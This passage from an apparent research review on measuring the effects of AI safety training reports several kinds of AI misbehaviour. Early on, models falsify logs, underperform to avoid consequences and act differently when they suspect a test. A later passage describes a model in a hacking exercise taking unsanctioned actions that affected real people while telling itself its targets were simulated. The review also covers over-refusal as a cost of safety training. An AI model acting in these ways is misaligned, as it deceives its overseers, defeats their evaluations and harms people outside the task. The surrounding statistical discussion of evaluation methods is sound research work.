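In the log test, which is more informative, 54.9% of runs late in the capability training contained metagaming and 95.2% ended in a misaligned action. Therefore, at least 91% of the runs with metagaming ended in a misaligned action, so thinking about oversight did very little to prevent such actions.

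Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared this late stage with the released o3, which had been through alignment training.

| Test | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a consequence | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The same later training cut misaligned actions by a factor of 136 on the log test and multiplied them by six on the other. Rising awareness is not a simple explanation for either result. In the log test, metagaming nearly disappeared along with the misbehavior. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its metagaming, and the researchers could not yet tell which. In the other test, metagaming and misbehavior rose together. The model is told in that test that it is being evaluated and that a high score will block its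 deployment, so awareness comes with a reason to misbehave.

### Awareness in tests and in real use

A model's awareness of being tested can inflate a test result only if it is more common in the test than in real use. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues measured this difference for GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or real traffic. They also used automated monitors to search the original chains of thought for stated awareness of an alignment test and for metagaming.

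| Source of transcripts | Labeled a test | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

Across all six groups of traditional tests, including two not shown here, the detector labeled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a particular file. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

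A model's ability to identify a test is a poor predictor of whether it will think about being tested. The detector recognized almost every mathematics transcript as a test, but GPT-5.2 had metagamed in only 1.5% of them. The detector also recognized the scheming and reward-hacking tests about equally well, but GPT-5.2 had stated its awareness 22 times as often in the scheming tests as in the reward-hacking tests. The detector had an advantage over the model that took the test, because it saw the whole transcript and was asked directly about it.

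The rates still differ greatly, at 26.8% in scheming tests and 0.018% in real use. Williams and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.2 mentioned a test or metagamed, monitors more often judged that this had affected its decisions in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would therefore do so often in scheming tests but rarely in ordinary chats.

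### Newer models

Awareness seems even more common in models from late 2026. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The institute's December post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes how several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

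The 96% is not comparable with GPT-5.2's 26.8%, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is. Counts of stated awareness can also be too low. Anthropic found significant rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, and noted that the model did not always state it.

To get around this problem, Anthropic also looks for awareness in a model's internal activity. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

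This comes closer to measuring whether a model acts on its awareness, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse the resulting choices were. The objection is fair, because without that estimate the share of affected transcripts can't be converted into a change in the failure rate. The figures do allow a rough upper limit on the effect. If the scores captured every case of awareness that mattered, and the model never misbehaved in those cases, the rise from 36% to 43% would reduce failures by a factor of only 1.12. A much larger improvement from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 on the same audits would need another explanation.

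Believing that a situation is a test can also make behavior worse. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

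The second result suggests that the stated belief was sometimes an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In the earlier formula, v can be higher than u, in which case a rise in awareness would make safety training look less effective than it was.

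Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these investigations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. They can study the same incident and still disagree because lower attack rates alone are consistent with both explanations.

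### How much of the thirtyfold result awareness could explain

Suppose that an aware model never acts covertly and that training leaves its behavior in other situations unchanged. The reduction factor is then

(1 − a₀) / (1 − a₁).

If awareness of being tested starts at 20%, close to o3's stated rate late in its capability training, a rise to 50% cuts the measured rate of covert actions by a factor of only 1.6, and a rise to 90% cuts it by a factor of 8. Awareness would have to reach 97.5% to produce the factor of 32.5 that OpenAI measured for o3.

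Awareness has to explain only why misbehavior fell more on the covert-action tests than on Chat Deception, where deception fell by a factor of 2.2. If training reduced misbehavior by that same factor in both kinds of situation when the model didn't recognize a test, awareness would have to account for a further factor of about 15 on the covert-action tests. To do that, it would have to rise from 20% to about 95%.

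Stated awareness has been well below 95% in the OpenAI models that have published figures. In GPT-5.2, for example, it was 26.8% on scheming tests. If only stated awareness affected behavior, it could explain just a small part of the gap. But GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, and a model may act on a suspicion that it doesn't write down, so a 95% rate of awareness, stated or unstated, can't be ruled out.

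Awareness of being tested probably matters less in Chat Deception, because its conversations are meant to resemble real use, and GPT-5.2 labeled only about 5% of real conversations as tests. But the other explanations for the gap have not been ruled out, and no study has shown how much of it comes from awareness.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest experiment would run models from before and after safety training on the same tasks, with and without a statement that the task is a test, and compare the log-odds shift under the two conditions. In peralice's comparison of two Fable models, the shift was 0.9 without the statement and 2.7 with it. Because the stated purpose mattered so much in Hsu and Arnesen's experiments, testers should vary it separately from whether the model is told that the task is a test.

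If the statement makes no difference, though, the model may already have recognized the test without it, so testers also need to lower the model's awareness that it is being tested. They could edit the reasoning or suppress internal features, as in the o3 and Sonnet 4.5 experiments. They would need to do this in both the earlier and the later model, then compare the two at the same level of awareness. Suppressing unrelated features to the same degree would show whether the intervention itself makes a model misbehave.

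Another approach is to build tests that models can't recognize. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI company, and the models they tested did little better than chance at telling these coding tasks from real deployment data. UK AISI found that two later models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but it could not rule out that awareness of being tested had affected the result. To measure how this awareness changes the effect of training, a tester could make several versions of one scenario that differ in realism but offer the same temptation to misbehave. If awareness inflates the effect, training should reduce misbehavior less in the more realistic versions.

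Developers could also train a comparison model with reinforcement learning that has no safety content but raises awareness of being tested by the same amount. Any fall in covert actions in that model could not come from safety training. If covert actions fell further in the safety-trained model, the extra fall would be hard to attribute to awareness.

Chat Deception may be the most useful place to try these methods on the anti-scheming result. If telling the model that the conversation is a test of honesty changed the reduction from twofold to about thirtyfold, awareness would be the leading explanation for the gap. If the statement clearly raised awareness but the reduction stayed near twofold, the cause would more likely be the prompts, the grader or the limits of what the training taught.

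## Reporting the spread and comparing interventions

Readers often can't tell which of these explanations applies to a published result because the numbers they need are missing. Fuller reporting would show how much the effects of training vary and let readers compare different kinds of training.

### What to report for each set of prompts

Researchers have no agreed standard for reporting this spread or comparing interventions. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of language models that support medical decisions, notes that no single guideline covers such tests, so it adapts several from medical research. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) includes a checklist that recommends reporting confidence intervals and the variation in scores between random seeds, prompt rewordings and grader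 versions. A comparison of a model before and after safety training needs to report some further items.

The numbers of failures and responses, before and after training, are the easiest figures to report and the most useful. A reader can use these four numbers to calculate any effect measure and its sampling error. For example, a fall from 2% to 0.2% could be a fall from 10 failures to 1 in 500 responses, or from 1,000 to 100 in 50,000, and only the larger test would measure the effect precisely. If the tester sampled several responses to each prompt, the reader also needs the number of prompts.

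Papers should give both the absolute reduction and the log-odds shift, with intervals. The absolute reduction shows how many failures the training prevents on a given set of prompts, while the log-odds shift is easier to compare between sets with different baselines. Gringras suggests adding the "number needed to harm", which is 1 divided by the increase in the failure rate. For the map-reduce scaffold it was 14, or one extra failure for every 14 cases. For safety training, 1 divided by the reduction in the failure rate gives the number of responses per failure prevented.

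Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the prompts, especially whether they kept any because a model had failed on them. If so, the researchers should name that model, since this selection favors models with different weaknesses. The label "out-of-distribution" is not enough to describe how the prompts relate to the training data. Researchers can report separately whether the subject, type of failure, format and tools also appeared in training.

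Reports need to give the most detail on grader accuracy. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that Tamsal and Rusert found the choice of evaluator inflated the measured safety change in fine-tuned models about threefold. In the paper's own tests, some graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters labeled compliant responses as evasive, and measured jailbreak success differed by a factor of 22 to 25. The paper recommends publishing the exact grading instructions and how many responses each grader put in each class, which would make it easy to spot a grader that almost never uses the "compliant" label.

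*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for reports to state whether anyone checked an automated grader against people or another grader. If people did the checking, the report should give their number, their qualifications, how often they agreed with the grader, and whether they checked every item or only some. When measuring the effect of safety training, the check should cover each prompt set and both models, because a grader's error rates can differ between prompt sets and between models.

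Publishing the responses lets other people rescore them. In tests of small language models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that one scoring choice moved accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, more than any change of model did. Reading responses can also expose bugs. Gringras measured a gap of 48 points between two software frameworks on a test of factual recall. The scoring program searched for a single capital letter and had counted the pronoun "I" as an answer. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. Repeating the analysis under many assumptions had not revealed the mistake.

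Repeating the training with different seeds shows whether the effect came from the method or from a lucky run. Three runs are too few to measure the variation precisely, but they would reveal a method that works only sometimes.

The last item is the rate of wrongly refused requests, because a model can avoid almost any failure by refusing more often. In the experiment on beneficial traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues reported that the trained model scored perfectly on the conversations about emotional reliance that neither model refused, but it refused 40% of all conversations in that test, compared with 7% for the baseline. Some of those refusals may have been appropriate, so the refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones is a better measure.

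Researchers should also choose their main analysis before they see the results. In the main analysis by Gringras, the multi-agent scaffold lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points. In an exploratory analysis that combined nine choices in 384 ways, 74.2% of the combinations showed a significant improvement. A researcher who chose the analysis after seeing the results could have reported either result.

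### A filled-in example

The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe one safety-trained model on three sets of prompts, with one response per prompt.

| Item | Ordinary chats | Jailbreaks | Office tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the prompts were chosen | At random from past traffic | An older model had failed on them | Written by outside testers |
| Relation to training data | Same subjects and format | Same subjects, new attack methods | No tools in training |
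| Failures before training | 60 of 20,000 (0.3%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Failures after training | 15 of 20,000 (0.075%) | 24 of 600 (4%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Absolute reduction (95% interval) | 0.23 points (0.14 to 0.31) | 36 points (32 to 40) | 10 points (3 to 17) |
| Log-odds shift (95% interval) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.0) | 2.8 (2.3 to 3.2) | 0.5 (0.2 to 0.9) |
| Log-odds shift in two more training runs | 1.3 and 1.6 | 2.5 and 3.0 | 0.1 and 0.7 |
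| Flagged responses that people confirmed, before and after | 54 of 60, 9 of 15 | 232 of 240, 22 of 24 | 87 of 90, 57 of 60 |
| Failures that people found in 200 unflagged responses, before and after | 0, 0 | 6, 1 | 4, 5 |
| Harmless requests refused, before and after | 1.0%, 1.6% | 5%, 9% | 2%, 7% |

The intervals treat the two models' responses as independent. Since both models received the same prompts, a paired analysis would usually give somewhat narrower intervals.

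The tenfold reduction on jailbreaks is an incomplete summary of the table. It may also be too high, because an older model's failures determined which jailbreaks went into the test. On ordinary chats, the measured reduction is fourfold, but the failures that people confirmed fell sixfold, from 54 before training to 9 after. The effect on office tasks is small and almost disappeared in one of the other training runs.

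The table also allows a rough comparison of the benefits and harms of training. In ordinary chats, training prevented about one failure per 440 responses, while wrong refusals rose by 0.6 points, or one per 170 harmless requests. Training therefore added more than two wrong refusals for each failure it prevented. That may be worthwhile if the failures are instructions for making weapons, but not if they are mild rudeness.

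Published results rarely allow this much analysis. For example, Jagadeesh and colleagues report that misbehavior fell from 68.0% in the baseline to 39.4% in the trained model on a set of anti-scheming tests, and from 91.3% to 67.8% on deceptive tool use. The log-odds shifts are 1.2 and 1.6, but a reader can't calculate an interval for either without the number of responses behind each percentage.

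### Separating the average from the spread

Once a paper has an effect for each prompt set, it needs a way to summarize them. Medical researchers often use a random-effects model, which treats each measured effect as the sum of three parts:

yⱼ = μ + uⱼ + eⱼ.

Here yⱼ is the measured log-odds shift on prompt distribution j, and μ is the average true shift over all such distributions. The true shift on distribution j differs from that average by uⱼ, and eⱼ is sampling error. Testing more prompts from the same distribution shrinks eⱼ but leaves uⱼ unchanged. The standard deviation of the uⱼ, called τ (tau), measures how much the true effect varies.

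To estimate μ, the analyst takes a weighted average of the measured effects, with weights of 1/(sⱼ² + τ²), where sⱼ is the standard error on set j. If sampling error is small compared with τ, every prompt set gets nearly the same weight, even if one contains a hundred times as many prompts as another. Dividing total failures by total responses would instead make the result depend mostly on the largest set.

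Suppose a safety-trained model shows log-odds shifts of 3.6, 2.4, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 on five prompt sets, each large enough to make sampling error negligible.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 9.5 / 5 | 1.9 |
| Standard deviation between sets (τ) | √(5.92 / 4) | 1.22 |
| Standard error of the mean | 1.22 / √5 | 0.54 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 1.9 ± 2.78 × 0.54 | 0.4 to 3.4 |
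| 95% prediction interval for a new set | 1.9 ± 2.78 × √(1.22² + 0.54²) | −1.8 to 5.6 |

The multiplier of 2.78 comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sets. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The confidence interval for the average effect lies entirely above zero, so the training clearly helps on average. The prediction interval for the true effect on one new prompt distribution includes zero and negative values. If the new distribution had a baseline failure rate of 10%, the average effect would lower it to 1.6%, and the ends of the prediction interval correspond to rates of 0.04% and 40%. The training helped on all five sets, but these results don't rule out harm on a sixth. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the chance of harm is about 11%.

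More prompt sets would narrow the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. With 50 sets and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would be 1.6 to 2.2, but the prediction interval would still be −0.6 to 4.4. Even when the average is known almost exactly, the effect on a new distribution remains uncertain because the effect really does differ between distributions.

Papers that report only the mean and its confidence interval hide how much the effect varies between sets of prompts. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) illustrates the problem with two sets of trials that have the same estimated mean and standard error. One contains eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, with no detectable variation in effect. The other contains 80 invented trials whose effects vary widely in size and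 direction.

*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that resembles the five prompt sets. In seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine, patients on the drug improved by an average of 3.57 points more than those on a placebo, on a 60-point depression scale. The confidence interval for that average ran from 2.17 to 4.97 points, but the widest of several prediction intervals ran from a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of 0.94. The drug clearly helps on average, but in some similar group of patients it might do nothing or make them slightly worse.

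### How far to trust a prediction interval

Different software can produce different prediction intervals from the same data. The Cochrane handbook's formula uses one degree of freedom fewer than the number of studies, as in the table above. Higgins and colleagues originally proposed two fewer, which would widen the example's interval to between −2.3 and 6.1. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes that choice as an ad hoc modification, and Mátrai and colleagues find no convincing theoretical basis for it. Some programs use a multiplier of 1.96 by default, which would narrow the interval to between −0.7 and 4.5. All three intervals include zero, but in other cases the formula could determine whether harm seems possible, so papers should state which one they used.

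A 95% prediction interval should contain the true effect in a new study 95% of the time, but only on average across many such intervals. Mátrai and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of five studies with highly variable effects. Even with the method whose average coverage was closest to 95%, about 60% of the intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. A single interval from five prompt sets is therefore probably too wide, but it could be far too narrow. Cochrane encourages prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies, so five sets are at the lower limit.

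A more basic objection is that safety benchmarks are not a random sample. Researchers build them around failures they already know about and copy formats from one another. No one has a list of all possible uses of a language model from which to draw five at random, so it is unclear what population a "new distribution" would come from.

Medical trials are not a random sample either, and Higgins and colleagues answer the objection by dropping the idea of sampling. They argue that the model requires only a judgment of exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst expects the effects to be similar but not identical and has no reason to expect any particular one to be larger than another. If the analyst expects a known feature of the studies to influence the effects, they can include it in the model and apply the judgment to the remaining variation.

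The assumption that prompt sets are exchangeable holds less well for safety training than the equivalent assumption does for drug trials. A developer who has trained a model only on chats has good reason to expect a smaller effect on tasks with tools, so chat and tool-use sets aren't exchangeable. Including tool use as a variable in the statistical model would help in principle, but five prompt sets are too few to estimate its influence. A prediction interval from five chat benchmarks should therefore be applied only to other chat benchmarks.

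Within that limit, the interval's main conclusion doesn't depend on the effects following a bell curve. If a sixth set is exchangeable with the five, each of the six is equally likely to have the smallest effect. The new effect then has a one in six chance of being below 0.5, the lowest so far, and the data don't limit how far below it could be. A tester would need results from 19 sets to reduce that chance to 5%.

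The Cochrane handbook considers the interval more useful for summarizing the spread among the studies already in the analysis than for prediction. As a summary, an interval of −1.8 to 5.6 means that the effect varies too much between the tested sets for the average to describe any one of them. If benchmarks resemble each other more than real uses do, the true spread is even wider.

### Comparing two interventions

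Because effects vary so much between prompt sets, comparing two papers' reduction factors can put their methods in the wrong order. Suppose one starting model fails on 20% of chat requests and 20% of tool-using tasks, and method Y reduces failures more than method X on both.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on chats after training | 1% | 0.8% |
| Failure rate on tool-using tasks after training | 10% | 5% |
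| Factor on a test with 90% chats and 10% tool-using tasks | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Factor on a test with 20% chats and 80% tool-using tasks | 2.4 | 4.8 |

If the inventors of method X publish its factor of 10.5 from the test with mostly chats, and the inventors of method Y publish its factor of 4.8 from the other test, X will look more than twice as good, even though Y would have beaten it on either test.

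Different graders or different starting models could produce the same mistake even with identical prompts.

A fair comparison of two methods applies both to the same starting model with the same training budget, then tests the resulting models on the same prompts with the same grader. The budget matters because more data can improve a method's results, as it did in Anthropic's training on ethical dilemmas. The beneficial-trait experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, with its matched comparison models, comes close to this design. Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning each method, because people tend to work harder on their own method than on the one they want to beat.

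The analyst then calculates the difference between the two methods separately for each prompt set. With a shared starting model, the baseline cancels out, so the difference in log-odds shifts is simply

ln[odds of failure after X] − ln[odds of failure after Y].

A positive difference favors method Y. The next table uses the five shifts from the earlier example as method X's results and adds invented results for method Y.

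| Prompt set | Shift with X | Shift with Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.4 |

Comparing the two methods on the same prompt sets gives a difference of 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.5. If their results had come from different sets, the interval would have been −1.3 to 2.1, too wide to show which method was better. The prediction interval for the difference on a new set is 0.1 to 0.7. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that method Y would beat method X on a similar new set, but would not know how much either would help there.

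The effects of real methods may not rise and fall together so closely across sets of prompts. One method might work better on chats and the other on tasks with tools. The differences between their effects would then vary in sign, their prediction interval would include zero, and the better choice would depend on the intended use.

Counting significant results is a poor substitute for this analysis. If method X has a significant effect on four sets and Y on three, Y may just have had a smaller test on one of them. The Cochrane handbook calls it "extremely misleading" to compare subgroups by statistical significance alone, and the same reasoning applies to comparing methods. The comparison should directly test the difference between the methods' effects.

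Both methods also need the same check for wrong refusals. If method Y prevents more failures but makes the model refuse twice as many harmless requests, it may only be making the model more cautious. One way to find out is to adjust the methods until both models refuse harmless requests equally often, then compare their failure rates.

### Whether rankings hold from one test to another

If one model or method ranked above another on every test, developers could choose between them without knowing the exact size of any effect. The evidence on whether rankings are this stable seems contradictory, and almost all of it comes from comparing models rather than training methods.

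The most encouraging result is from Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. They gave 15 models from four companies 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. A grader checked each response for any misaligned behavior. For 11 of the models, they could compare the scores with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to test for serious misalignment. Both tests ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

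Jagadeesh and colleagues found much less agreement. They collected the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of evaluations. The average correlation was 0.107, where 1 means that two evaluations put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

Gringras asked how reliable a model's average safety score would be if a tester had used other benchmarks and scaffolds. The answer is a generalizability coefficient, defined as

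G = (variance between models' true averages) / (that variance + error variance).

The error variance here is how much a model's measured average varies with the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds. G ranges from 0, for a useless ranking, to 1, for a perfectly reliable one. The estimate from five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

The last column below gives the share of model pairs that would keep their order, which makes the results easier to compare. The share in the first row is an actual count. The others are conversions that assume scores follow a bell curve, and the one in the last row also treats G as the expected correlation between two similar sets of tests.

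| Comparison | Models | Correlation or G | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat and Petri | 11 from several companies | 0.973 | 96% |
| WildChat and real ChatGPT traffic, one type of failure at a time | 5 from OpenAI | 0.57 on average | about 70% |
| Two of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | 13 from OpenAI | 0.107 on average | about 54% |
| Two average scores from different benchmarks and scaffolds | 5 from different companies | 0.251 (0 to 0.879) | about 58% (50% to 84%) |

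Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so the bottom two rows are close to chance. G was estimated from only five models, so its interval is wide and doesn't rule out a fairly reliable ranking. The estimate also depends on details of the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include a sixth model with missing data, and 0 before Gringras excluded faulty records. The intervals for all of these estimates start at zero.

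Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies averaged over different amounts of material. The correlation of 0.107 is between single evaluations, whereas WildChat and Petri each combine many kinds of failure into one score. If n tests have an average correlation of r with each other and with n further tests of the same kind, the averages of the two groups have a correlation of about

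nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If single tests correlate at r = 0.107, two averages of n = 33 tests each would correlate at 0.8. Two broad averages can therefore agree well even if the single tests behind them hardly agree. The average score in the scaffolding study covers only four benchmarks, which measure properties as different as social bias and truthfulness. Most of its error comes from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. Gringras projects that G would rise to 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

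Models that differ a lot are also easier to rank, and the WildChat comparison includes models from several companies and release dates, with a clear trend over time. In the scaffolding study, the variance between models' true averages was about 0.0007, or a standard deviation of only 2.6 percentage points. The value of G implies that the choice of tests added an error of about 4.5 points. If the standard deviation between models had been 14 points, G would have been 0.9 with the same error.

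WildChat and Petri may also agree because they measure much the same thing. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations might reveal a broad tendency that also governs behavior in high-stakes situations. Alternatively, they suggest, Petri's overall score might depend mostly on common faults, such as invented facts and poor judgment about refusals, rather than on the rare serious failures it was designed to find. They are unsure which explanation is right. The second seems more likely because the specific evaluations at OpenAI correlate so weakly, but settling the question would require separate Petri scores for each type of failure.

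The agreement also has some weak points. Sheahan and Carroll inferred the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates. Their grader was an OpenAI model, which might favor other OpenAI models. Using another OpenAI model as the grader reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but both graders could have the same bias. Such a bias would be more likely to weaken the agreement with Anthropic's tool than to produce it.

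The correlations at OpenAI are weak, but larger than chance would produce. When Jagadeesh and colleagues shuffled the scores at random, the average correlation nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, well below the observed 0.107. They also combined all but one of the evaluations into a single score and used it to predict the models' order on the remaining one. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.288. Some of the correlation between evaluations reflects general ability, since the average fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for performance in science, mathematics and coding. Scores were not strongly correlated even between EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking.

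These results are consistent with each other if broad averages can separate good models from bad ones but can't reliably rank models that are close in quality, or predict which will do better on a particular type of failure. Two training methods applied to the same model will often produce models that are close in quality, because they differ only in the last stage of training. A developer choosing between methods for a coding agent will therefore learn more from paired differences on several sets of coding tasks than from an overall safety score. For a similar reason, Gringras proposes a scorecard with a separate cell for every combination of benchmark and scaffold, and no total.

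## From test results to deployment

A developer who has picked the better of two training methods still doesn't know how many failures it will prevent once people use the model. The number depends on what people ask as well as on how the model responds, and test sets rarely contain each kind of prompt in the same proportion as real use.

### Reweighting a test result

Suppose that real use consists of several types of prompt. If type k makes up a share wₖ of all use, and the model fails on a fraction rₖ of such prompts, then

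deployment rate = Σ wₖrₖ.

The same formula gives the failure rate on a test, with the test's shares in place of wₖ. The next table uses invented numbers for a test of mostly openly harmful requests.

| Type of prompt | Share of test | Share of use | Failure rate before and after training | Failures per 100,000 responses in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 95% | 0.1% | 40% to 1.6% | 40 to 2 |
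| Long conversations with hidden risks | 5% | 1% | 10% to 8% | 100 to 80 |
| Ordinary requests | 0% | 98.9% | 0.1% to 0.09% | 99 to 89 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 38.5% to 1.9% on the test | 239 to 171 |

The failure rate falls by a factor of 20 on the test but only 1.4 in use. Training nearly eliminated failures on openly harmful requests, but those requests had caused only a sixth of the failures in use. Eliminating every failure on them would alone have reduced failures in use by a factor of just 1.2.

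A developer who knows the shares of use can apply the formula to any test, but the result is right only under two conditions. The first is that the test covered every type of prompt that matters. If untested types make up a share u of use, the deployment rate could be anywhere from the sum for the tested types to that sum plus u. A test that leaves out types making up 1% of use could miss up to 1,000 failures per 100,000 responses, four times the total in the example.

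The other condition is that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use on prompts of the same type. This fails if the model responds differently when it detects a test, or if the tester picked the hardest examples of each type. Narrower types reduce the problem of hard examples but require more prompts and more detailed data on use.

Publicly available safety benchmarks fall far short of covering ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the text of two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 with each other but less than 0.06 with the real queries. They may still resemble requests from people who want to misuse a model, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

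### Gains on tests and gains in real traffic

OpenAI has published enough figures to compare the gain on a test with the gain in real use for one pair of models. The next table shows how often GPT-5.1 and its successor GPT-5.2 produced disallowed content on Challenging Prompts, the test that OpenAI built from earlier failures, and in real ChatGPT traffic. A factor below 1 means that GPT-5.2 had the higher rate.

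| Category | Challenging Prompts | Real traffic, per 100,000 responses | Factor on the test | Factor in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% to 0.9% | 9.4 to 7.2 | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 16.3% to 7.7% | 23.6 to 13.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% | 70.4 to 56.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% to 2.1% | 19.7 to 24.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
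| Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

In all six categories, the newer model compared more favorably with its predecessor on the test than on real traffic. Sexual content became less common on the test but much more common in real traffic.

Some of these gaps could be chance. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations for each model, so the traffic figures for sexual content involving minors come from roughly 19 and 14 flagged responses, and the true reduction factor could be from 0.7 to 2.6. The test figures would fit a fall from 10 failures to 1, which is just as imprecise. For hate, the flagged responses in traffic fell from about 76 to 36, so the true factor is between 1.4 and 3.2, well below the 7.6 measured on the test. The traffic figures also come from different weeks, so they include any change in what users asked.

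### How deployment simulation works

A developer can test the new model on a random sample of real conversations instead of defining types of prompt and estimating their shares. Each type, including those nobody thought of, then appears in the sample about as often as it does in use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use a five-step version of this method, which they call deployment simulation.

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
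2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind, and use its measured rate as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. This gave three forecasts, each using conversations with one model to predict the behavior of the next. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 categories, 11 of disallowed content and nine of misaligned behavior or awareness of being tested. GPT-5 graded only the last response in each conversation.

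The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, traffic from OpenAI's coding product and API, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data. The forecasts therefore cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, and some of the excluded traffic probably involves more tool use.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcome. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they improved the simulation, then registered a new set on April 20, a day before they looked at the real rates. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

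### How accurate the forecasts were

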